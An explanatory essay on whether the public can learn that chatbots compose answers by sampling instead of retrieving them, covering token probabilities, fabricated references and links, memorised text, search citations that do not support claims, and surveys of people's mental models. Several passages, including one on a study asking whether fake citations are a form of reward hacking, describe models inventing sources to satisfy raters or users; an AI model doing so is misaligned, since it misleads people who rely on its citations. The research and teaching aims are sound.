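# Can the public be taught that generative models sample and don't retrieve?

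## What does it mean to say that a generative model samples?

A generative model is a computer system that learns from a large body of examples and then produces new text, images or sound resembling them. A language model is a generative model for text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product that lets people converse with a language model, often with web search, stored files and other tools.

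A language model by itself composes each answer piece by piece from probabilities it acquired in training, a process engineers call sampling. Many people suppose instead that a chatbot finds its answers somewhere, as a search engine finds pages. A composed answer can contain a fact, quotation or reference that nobody ever recorded, in the same fluent prose as a true one. Whether the public can learn this, and whether people who have learned it accept fewer wrong answers or pass on fewer invented sources, depends first on teaching it accurately. The popular short version, that a chatbot never looks anything up and just predicts the next word, is only partly right about the products people use in late 2026.

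### One piece at a time

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with a fixed recipe for combining them with the prompt's tokens. The recipe produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and rescaling turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A short decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the prompt. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and this repeats until the procedure picks a marker for the end of the answer.

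The weights come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights to lower a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word in the text was "Canberra", the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.90, and 2.53 if the model gave it 0.08. The penalty depends on how well the model's probabilities match the text, not on whether the text is true. But most texts that name the capital of Australia name it correctly, so the true answer becomes the likely one as a by-product.

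In an invented example where each word is one token, the model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to all other words together. The decoding procedure then generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.90 selects Canberra, a number from 0.90 to 0.98 selects Sydney, and anything higher selects one of the remaining words. In a thousand runs of the same prompt, about 900 answers would be Canberra, about 80 would be Sydney and about 20 would be something else. The model and its probabilities are the same in every run, so the answers differ only because the random number does.

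An unlucky draw also affects the text that follows, which matters at least as much. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the model computes the next probabilities for a sentence in which Sydney is the capital. The likely continuations fit that sentence, and might mention the harbour or the city's founding. The model may later generate a correction, as recent models that write out long intermediate reasoning often do. Otherwise, the text builds on the mistake just as fluently.

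Developers can sharpen or flatten the odds before the draw with a setting called temperature, written T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / [p(1)^(1/T) + p(2)^(1/T) + …]

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.8168, and 0.81 divided by 0.8168 is about 0.99. The sum treats the "other" words as a single candidate, a simplification that changes the result little. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so the procedure takes square roots.

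| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.992 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Sydney | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Other | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

As T approaches zero, Canberra's probability approaches 1 and the draw is effectively no longer random. Engineers call this limit greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Another common setting, nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens before drawing. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would keep only Canberra and Sydney and rescale their probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.08.

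Image generators also draw from learned probabilities, but most use a method called diffusion instead of working from left to right. Training adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the model until it can estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time, guided by the text description, until a picture remains. The randomness comes mainly from the starting noise, and the whole image changes at every step. Some newer generators instead produce a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence. Both methods can produce what looks like a photograph of a scene that never took place. Such images, video and sound are called synthetic media, or deepfakes when they pass as genuine.

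### A record or nothing

A database retrieves information by finding a stored record and returning its content, or it returns an empty result. If the content is wrong, the mistake is in a specific record, where somebody can find and correct it. Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, note that it is easy to build a question-answering system on this principle that never fabricates. Such a system could consist of a fixed list of questions with their answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, but it could do very little.

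A language model never returns an empty result, as a database search can. For any prompt, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so the model always samples one. It generates "I don't know" in the same way, and only where training has made those words likely.

Sampling leads almost automatically to invented references. Suppose a user asks for a study of shift work and memory in nurses. References have a regular form (surname, year, title, journal, page numbers), and the model has learned many entries for each part that suit the subject. Say that a suitable study exists, and that the model gives the correct entry a probability of 0.8 for each of the five parts, provided that the earlier parts are correct. The whole reference then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of being correct. About two times in three, the user receives a reference with at least one false part,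 such as a real researcher paired with a title that nobody wrote. If no suitable study exists, the model can produce a reference just as easily.

Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They received three titles, from three universities, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles sound like the work of a machine learning specialist, but none is correct, and the correct year is 2001. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney who had filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT fabricated (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). Researchers usually call such output "hallucination". "Fabrication" is clearer, as long as readers don't take it to imply intention.

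### Random drawing is not what makes a model wrong

Random drawing causes some of a model's errors. In the Canberra example, the most likely word is the right one, so always choosing it (greedy decoding) would give the right answer every time. The model answers "Sydney" only when the random draw picks a less likely word.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of a minor poet and assigns probabilities of 0.40 to Leeds, 0.35 to York and 0.25 to Hull, when the truth is York. Random drawing produces the right answer 35% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, produces Leeds on every run. It removes the variation but not the error, and the answer looks more dependable because it never changes. For the same reason, agreement among repeated answers is at best an imperfect sign of truth.

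Kalai and colleagues report two small trials that show the difference. They asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. The model's probabilities were spread thinly over many dates, so its answers varied. They also asked the same model how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK. Ten attempts all gave 2 or 3, when the answer is 1. In this case most of the probability was on wrong answers, so changing the temperature would not have helped much. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

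The main argument of the paper is that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no false statement at all. It runs roughly as follows. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with plausible false ones, half and half, and asks for a verdict on each. Any language model can take this test, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain threshold probability. A model that fails the test often must therefore be giving real probability to false statements, and what has probability will sometimes come out. Writing err for the share of the model's output that is false, and err(test) for its share of wrong verdicts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

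err ≥ 2 × err(test) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures a certain mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that gets 10% of the verdicts wrong will then produce false statements at a rate of nearly 20% or more.

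For facts that follow no pattern, the paper gives an estimate that a non-mathematician can use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that the text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday. Knowing that fabrication is more common for rarely mentioned facts is more useful than knowing only that "AI makes things up".

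The proof covers models that have only been pretrained. Commercial models then go through post-training, which uses example dialogues and ratings of answers and could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" where appropriate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's own tests discourage this. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by always guessing. OpenAI's accompanying explanation, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%, so it ranks below the older model if only correct answers count.

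An experiment on invented references gives this account some support, though less than one might expect. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve open-weight models, some with only pretraining and some with post-training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the models without post-training and 56.7% in the models with it. Naboulsi then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models and slightly reduced it in the three original models without post-training, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on the surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works exist. The program scored the post-trained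 output higher 86% of the time, mostly because that output cited more.

So a rater who counts references without checking them would reward fabrication. It is less certain that models came to fabricate references this way. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where an honest answer is hardest, and it did not. Instruction-following alone would explain the same results, since the user asks for references and post-training has made the output likely to contain what the user asks for. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a single person checked the labels behind the automated judge.

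The leading models of late 2026 do better, at least on direct questions of fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall across fields such as law, health and engineering, and divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it didn't give a right answer, it nearly always declined or gave a partial one. By the same formula, o4-mini's rate in OpenAI's example would be about 99%, though on a different set of questions. Even the best models still can't recall many of the facts tested, and the highest accuracy, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1, is 68%. But models can learn to decline, so a lesson that chatbots always bluff would be out of date for some of them.

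### Text that a model has by heart

Memorisation is another exception to the slogan that models never store their sources. It means that a model's weights encode particular training texts closely enough for the model to reproduce them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word stretches of published books from four commercial models, although most of their attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that memorisation varied widely by book and by model. The 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to hold most of several books, and a few in full.

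A model that reproduces a memorised passage is still sampling, but one continuation is almost certain at every step. If the model gives the original wording a probability of 0.9 at each step, the chance of getting a 50-token passage exactly right is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. At 0.99 per step, the chance is about 60%. Researchers therefore measure memorisation as a probability. By this measure, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the models it tested had memorised *The Great Gatsby* far more strongly than *Orlando*, and that larger models had memorised more than smaller ones.

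Memorised text in a model is therefore unlike books in a library, where a reader can check the catalogue to see whether a book is held. A model gives no signal of when it is reproducing a text and when it is composing in the style of one. For example, it may produce four sentences of a famous speech correctly and then add a fifth that the speaker never said.

### When the chatbot does look things up

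Web search is the largest difficulty for the simple lesson that chatbots do not look things up. A chatbot with search sends a query to a search engine, receives pages, and answers with links beside its claims. Someone who has just learned the lesson and then sees a chatbot list the sites it is reading has good reason to drop the lesson.

Chatbots often answer without searching the web, and it is hard to predict when they will search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories that users had donated. Of 690,754 exchanges with ChatGPT, 42,273, or about 6%, involved a web search, and the share rose over time. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the developers' programming interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Hidden instructions explained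 part of the difference, but most of it lay in the models themselves. When the researchers gave one OpenAI model the search instructions of another, its searches fell from 634 to 478 per 1,000 prompts. A user who asks two chatbots the same question may get an answer based on a web search from one and an answer from the weights alone from the other.

A model that uses web search still samples. The search engine retrieves pages, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model composes its answer by drawing tokens as before. The added pages change the probabilities. If one of them states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the probability of "Canberra" might rise from 0.90 to 0.999. For a well-written page and a simple question, that is nearly as good as copying. In a long answer that blends twenty pages, the model could, in any sentence, attach a figure to the wrong country or add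 something from its weights that no page contained.

To measure how much of this happens, Amani and colleagues split searched answers into single claims and had an automated judge compare each claim with the pages the search had returned. Upwards of 15% to 20% of claims matched none of the pages. These claims presumably came from the weights, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that ChatGPT's adjacent citation supported. Search helped some models more than others. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, its accuracy score was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it; Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. The smaller of these differences is weak evidence, since the judge's quality scores came within one point of a human's only 67% to 77% of the time.

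Models that search the web can still invent links, which look like proof of retrieval. Rao and colleagues tested more than 53,000 web addresses cited by ten search-enabled models and research agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had neither a live page nor an archived one, and probably never existed. These figures are approximate because the archive misses some real pages. Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse as a group (10.7%) than models that search once (4.8%). Rao and colleagues suspect that the agents blend the patterns of addresses they have retrieved into new ones that look right, the same mechanism that produces invented references. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking whether an address works, the share of dead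 links fell below 1%. In more recent data from Amani and colleagues, invented links made up only 1% to 2% of citations.

Even when a citation links to a relevant page, the page may not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC had fourteen models write research reports with citations, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the leading commercial models, the links opened at least 94% of the time and the pages were on topic at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still opened and the pages stayed on topic.

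These figures probably make things look somewhat worse than they are. An automated judge did the marking and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and people had reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts beforehand. The method also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Still, other audits found similar problems. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put the citation accuracy of three AI search engines at 40% to 68%. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which query a database of case law before they answer.

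A model can depart from a page in its own prompt partly because its output also depends on its weights. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise. Their verdicts depended partly on whether the conclusion was familiar from the training text, regardless of the premise. A model may therefore be more likely to misreport a page that says something surprising.

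A retrieved page can also be wrong. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that about 16% of the sources that AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. A search engine that accurately retrieved such a page would still give the user text that another model sampled, along with a link to it.

Journalists have tested whole answers, with mixed results. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious faults of sourcing and 20% had major factual errors. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) still got false claims from several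 chatbots, including some it had already debunked in print. But *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), published the same month, reported a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Anyone who teaches that chatbots are unreliable has to say what they are comparing them with, and for foreign propaganda the comparison may favour the chatbot.

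### An accurate form of the lesson

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), by a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, is the most careful attempt to sort out the popular descriptions. Lin argues that each familiar slogan contains some truth but fails to separate things that are different. We need to distinguish a model's training from the finished product around it, the distribution the model has learned from any one sample, the places where information can be stored from one another, and competence at tasks from agency, meaning beliefs or intentions of one's own. The table summarizes Lin's six misconceptions.

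| Popular belief | What is right in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Pretraining does aim at the next token | Later training, tools and search change what the product can do |
| A model gives the average of the internet | Training fits common patterns | Bland answers come largely from temperature and other product choices; the distribution holds rare continuations too |
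| A model copies its training text | Some passages do come out word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| A chatbot remembers everything about its user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, and the prompt has a limited length | The product may store past conversations and insert them into later prompts |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add outside filters | Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
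| A model thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models are competent at many tasks | Competence does not show that a model has beliefs, and the lack of a human mind does not show incompetence |

Two of Lin's distinctions matter most for the question of sampling and retrieval. The distinction between a distribution and a sample explains why the same question can get different answers, and why one good or bad answer tells a user little about the next. The distinction between places of storage explains how web search fits in. Information can be in the weights, as a compressed and lossy residue of the training text. It can be in the prompt, which includes the conversation so far and any pages that a search has fetched. Or it can be in outside stores, such as the web, a company's documents or a log of earlier chats. In retrieval, the product copies selected parts of an outside store into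 the prompt. Sampling happens afterwards, every time, and draws on both the prompt and the weights.

An explanation for people who don't want the formula might go like this. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing words that are likely to come next. If it has first fetched documents, the likely words mostly follow those documents, though not always faithfully. If it has fetched nothing, they follow patterns learned in training, which work well for common knowledge and badly for obscure details, exact quotations and references. The prose sounds the same either way, so for anything important, the reader has to check that the source exists and read it to see whether it supports the claim.

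That is longer than the slogan, and people have to keep two processes in mind at once, but it remains true when a chatbot displays its search results. It also covers the error that is now more likely, which is a real page that does not support the sentence beside it. A person who has learned only that chatbots invent their sources would stop checking as soon as the link opened.

"Just autocomplete" is a worse lesson, even though pretraining does consist of predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues observe that, in purely statistical terms, the description is no more informative than saying that people speak one word at a time. The phrase also leads to bad predictions about what these products can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also cites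 FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that scored every candidate solution. Because the program discarded the bad candidates, the system could produce a reliable result even though any single sample from the model was unreliable.

Teaching people to distrust chatbots too much can also backfire. Someone who believes a chatbot is a glorified phone keyboard will expect it to fail at everything. When it answers most ordinary questions correctly, they may dismiss the warning about errors along with the comparison. A good lesson has to cover where errors are most common.

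### Over-reliance, under-reliance and discernment

Judging whether a lesson works requires terms for what could go wrong. Overtrust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Over-reliance is the behavior of accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, or genuine from fake, which is different from doubting everything.

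Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. A person who accepts all ten over-relies on it three times. A person who rejects all ten because a lesson frightened them never over-relies but under-relies seven times, which is worse for most purposes. Neither shows any discernment, because neither treats the right answers differently from the wrong ones. A person who accepts six of the right answers and one of the wrong ones makes two mistakes but shows fairly good discernment.

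## What do people think happens when they ask a chatbot a question?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a tool like ChatGPT does when it answers a question. They offered four descriptions, and the most popular one was wrong.

| What the tool is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
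| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The 28% who chose correctly barely exceeds the 25% expected from random picking. But people weren't picking at random, because then far more of them would have chosen the hidden human writer.

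Searchlight's own analysis dealt mainly with attitudes to AI, but it published the full data. Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, broke the answers down by group in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Among regular chatbot users, 27% chose the right description and 44% chose the database, almost exactly the same as everyone else. This is not very surprising, because a chatbot that correctly names the capital of Australia would show the same text whether it looked up the answer or drew it from learned probabilities. Users have reason to drop the database theory only when they see something odd, such as an invented reference or two different answers to one question.

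Respondents did much better when asked what chatbots are for, and 86% knew that they write and answer questions with text. When asked how the systems learn to write, 39% correctly answered that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means making things up, while 21% thought it meant images in the AI's mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Non-users did slightly better than users on this question, 52% to 49%, but the gap is too small to mean much.

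Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database trust those answers more than they should. That is plausible, but the figures cover beliefs rather than trust, and people with the same belief can draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Knowing that chatbots err without knowing why

More people know that chatbots make mistakes than know how the mistakes arise. Researchers at Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public information campaigns, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous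 30 days, although 27% said this happened only rarely.

None of this conflicts with the database theory, since databases and websites contain errors too. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents always checked, because AI was "getting information from Reddit" and other places where anyone can say anything. Another never checked: "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet." Both were describing retrieval, but they had different opinions of the sources. The first respondent's habit of looking for reputable sources would catch many fabrications. But someone who thinks every wrong answer comes from a bad web page has no reason to expect a chatbot to cite an article that doesn't exist.

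Some respondents had learned about fabrication by encountering it, and one reported receiving "references that didn't exist". When asked what else they wanted to know, people commonly asked how accurate the systems are, how exactly to check them, and where they get their information.

### Has the picture changed?

More people use chatbots than in 2025. In Britain, the share who had ever used a language model was 40% in a 2025 survey and 58% in a 2026 survey, according to figures collected in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), though different organisations ran the two surveys. In the US, 26% of people told Ipsos in November 2025 that they never used AI tools, and by the following April only 17% did, according to polls cited by Kelley and colleagues. The 2026 publications on people's beliefs about chatbots used other questions or studied narrower groups, so they don't show whether Searchlight's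 45% has risen or fallen.

The most informative study comes from Indonesia, where the government is introducing AI and coding into schools. *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (Aji, Amriani and colleagues, 2026) covers 132 teachers questioned between September and November 2025, two of whom were dropped because their answers looked AI-generated. The teachers were asked to explain in their own words what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. Most (69.2%) restated the question, saying for example that it processes the instruction and produces text. Another 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database. Six people (4.6%) used technical terms, mostly no more specific than "uses NLP techniques". Another 4.6% talked about the system learning the user's habits.

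The researchers recruited the teachers through their own professional networks, so the sample doesn't represent Indonesian teachers in general, let alone the public. A language model sorted the replies into the four groups, and its labels matched human judgement 95.6% of the time in a 10% sample. The main finding, that most people had no definite account to give, doesn't depend on fine distinctions between the groups.

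In Saudi Arabia, 330 people rated their own technical understanding of generative AI at 2.82 out of 5 on average, according to *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026). This rating measures their confidence and doesn't show how they thought the technology works.

*The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search* (Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from the early days of ChatGPT. In July and August 2023, 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the US were asked to mark nine statements as true, false or "I don't know". The average score was 3.5 out of 6 on the statements about how AI works and 1.5 out of 3 on those about the quality of its information. Random guessing between true and false would also give an average of 1.5 on the second set. Many people in every group chose "I don't know".

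In 2023, people who used ChatGPT to look up scientific information scored slightly higher on how AI works than people who didn't use it regularly, averaging 4.1 out of 6 against 3.4. They did no better on questions about the quality of its information, which matters more for spotting a false answer. Only 13% of the sample used ChatGPT regularly, and those who used it for science tended to be younger, male and better educated, so their higher scores may be due to those traits rather than to using ChatGPT. The gap in scores had vanished among the regular users Searchlight surveyed two years later, though the questions were too different for a strict comparison.

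### What people say in interviews

Interviews reach far fewer people than polls do, but they let people describe the mechanism in their own words. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* and had them draw what happens to a message after they send it. Eight described what the researchers called a "super searcher", which picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds. Four treated the process as a kind of magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, gave a roughly correct account, in which a trained model generates each word in turn with some randomness.

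People in the "super searcher" group differed on the details. One imagined rules matching keywords to databases, and another assumed that humans helped write the responses. So each wrong answer in the Searchlight poll resembles something people come up with unprompted.

Some people with technical knowledge still think that chatbots search for their answers. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 regular users, nearly all with master's degrees and many of them in design or computer science. Most could say that the answers come from a model trained on a great deal of internet text, but eleven were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce a particular answer. When discussing a single search, several went back to describing a database. One participant explained that the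 system "calculates the possibility of the appearance of [the] next word", but later said that it takes the question, finds matching resources in a database and assembles a response from them.

Such a person has the right slogan and can't use it. Another participant had noticed that answers were sometimes much better late at night and wondered whether heavy traffic on the website was to blame. Anyone who thinks in terms of sampling has a simpler explanation available, which is that answers vary from one draw to the next. (Traffic might conceivably matter too, if a company served a weaker model at busy times, but a difference between two answers is no evidence of it.)

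People also explain odd answers by what they think the machine wants. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, studied reactions to nonsensical output. Some participants stopped seeing a polite assistant and saw an alien, or a human-like being that might be hostile to people. Reactions varied with experience, as Ammari, Chen and colleagues note in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (2025). Users with a computer science background or long practice with language models treated a strange answer as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the machine's own act and found it frightening.

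The same person can hold both views. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, attributed human-like motives to the chatbots while accepting that the chatbots were statistical. In a US poll from September 2025 (Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*), 37% of 353 adults said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it probably or definitely doesn't, and 16% were unsure. The margin of error was nearly seven points, so the 37% is a rough figure, but the belief that AI assistants have intentions is far from fringe.

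The image-generator version of the lookup belief is that these systems copy existing pictures or paste pieces of them together. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains that the output is not a collage, because the system doesn't go back to its training examples while generating. The system can still come close to recreating an example that its weights encode well. It is unclear how common the collage belief is among the public, since these surveys and interviews dealt mostly with text.

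### What the multiple-choice question measures

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system operates, which they use to predict what it will do. A poll question like Searchlight's records only which of four sentences sounds most plausible to someone who may never have thought about it. The four shares add up to 100%, so none is left for "I don't know", the answer that many people gave in 2023.

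The Indonesian survey suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the pollsters had made the 69.2% of teachers with vague answers choose from a list, and a third of them had picked the database. Those 23%, plus the 21.5% who mentioned a search without prompting, would make about 45%, the same as Searchlight's figure. The match is a coincidence, and the two surveys covered different populations, Indonesian teachers and American adults. But a poll could get 45% even if only half of the people who chose "database" had any such idea beforehand.

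The poll is still useful. More people chose the database than the script, and in interviews people describe searches without being offered that option. A person who has to decide on the spot whether to trust an answer will probably rely on whatever explanation seems plausible, and for many people that is that the chatbot looked the answer up. The 45% figure is best read as the share who lean towards the database theory. The share who firmly believe it is smaller and unknown.

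The poll's wording also causes trouble. "Looking up the exact answer in a database" is false of a language model, but a chatbot with web search does look things up before it writes. By February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*). Those summaries appear on a search engine's page, usually with links, so retrieval is a natural guess. The teaching card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for AI literacy, handles this better than the poll. It explains that the model itself can't look anything up, that software outside the model may search the web, and that the two can give different answers. Fairer poll options would be "It finds an answer that somebody has already written and shows it to you" and "It may find some pages, and then it writes a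 new answer". The word "guessing" in the correct option probably also put some people off, because chatbots are right far more often than the word suggests.

Researchers often use similar questions to check whether a lesson has worked. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants who had just received an explanation of how the models work were asked whether they repeatedly predict the next most likely word, copy text, use search engines or follow strict rules. A learner who remembers the phrase "next word" can pick the right option without being able to apply the idea. Another question in the same study came closer to testing whether people understand sampling. It asked how the model selects a word, and the right answer was that it samples among the most likely words, while one wrong answer was that it always takes the most probable one.

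People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to whether they have grasped a particular idea such as sampling. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 61 non-experts use one of two interactive teaching tools, then tested them on nine learning objectives and asked how well they could explain each. Fifteen people gave themselves the same rating on all nine. The group that rated itself slightly higher on average (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30) answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Individuals who rated themselves higher did tend to know more overall.

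People can build a theory because an interviewer has asked for one, just as they can pick one because a pollster has listed it. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants described the process as a black box, then added, "I never thought about that before." Drawing exercises and thinking aloud during a real task help, because they give the person something concrete to explain. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people book a hotel through ChatGPT and Gemini, stopping before the final request, and then draw where their data went. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which used another company's booking service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own, and they trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. A question about trust alone would not have shown that they had a simpler picture of the arrangement they trusted more.

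### Asking people to predict

If people use mental models to make predictions, the natural test is to ask them what a chatbot will do in cases where retrieval and sampling lead to different results. Lincroft and colleagues partly did this by testing whether people recognise that wrong output comes from the way a model generates text and is not a bug, and whether they can tell producing an answer from retrieving one. But the test had only one multiple-choice question on each point, and picking the right statement from a list is easier than predicting what a chatbot will do.

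In *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), students play Twenty Questions with a language model that is supposed to have an object in mind. At one point the researchers regenerated the model's answer to a question from exactly the same preceding conversation. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its answer on whether the object was "relatively small", and the game moved towards different objects. Someone who thinks the model has stored an object would predict the same answer both times, while someone who understands sampling would say that it might change, because the model composes its answers as it goes along and has no object stored outside the text.

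Everyday situations can do the same work:

| Situation | Prediction from the lookup theory | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people ask a chatbot, with search off, for the birthday of an obscure person | The same date every time, or no result | Several different dates, or an admission that it doesn't know |
| Someone asks, with search off, for a study that nobody has done | No result | Sometimes a realistic reference to a study that doesn't exist |
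| Ten people ask for the capital of Australia | The same city every time, in the same words | The same city nearly every time, in different words |
| A chatbot with search puts a working link beside a sentence | The page contains what the sentence says | The page is usually on the topic but may not support the sentence |

The test should include an easy question, such as the capital of Australia, because otherwise a person who has merely become suspicious of AI would score well by predicting failure every time. For the same reason, it should ask how often something will happen, not just whether it can. In an invented example, researchers ask a particular chatbot for a non-existent study 100 times, and it fabricates a reference 40 times. Three respondents are asked how many fabrications to expect in ten attempts, and they predict zero, five and ten. The true rate is four in ten, so they are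 off by four, one and six, and the most suspicious respondent does worst.

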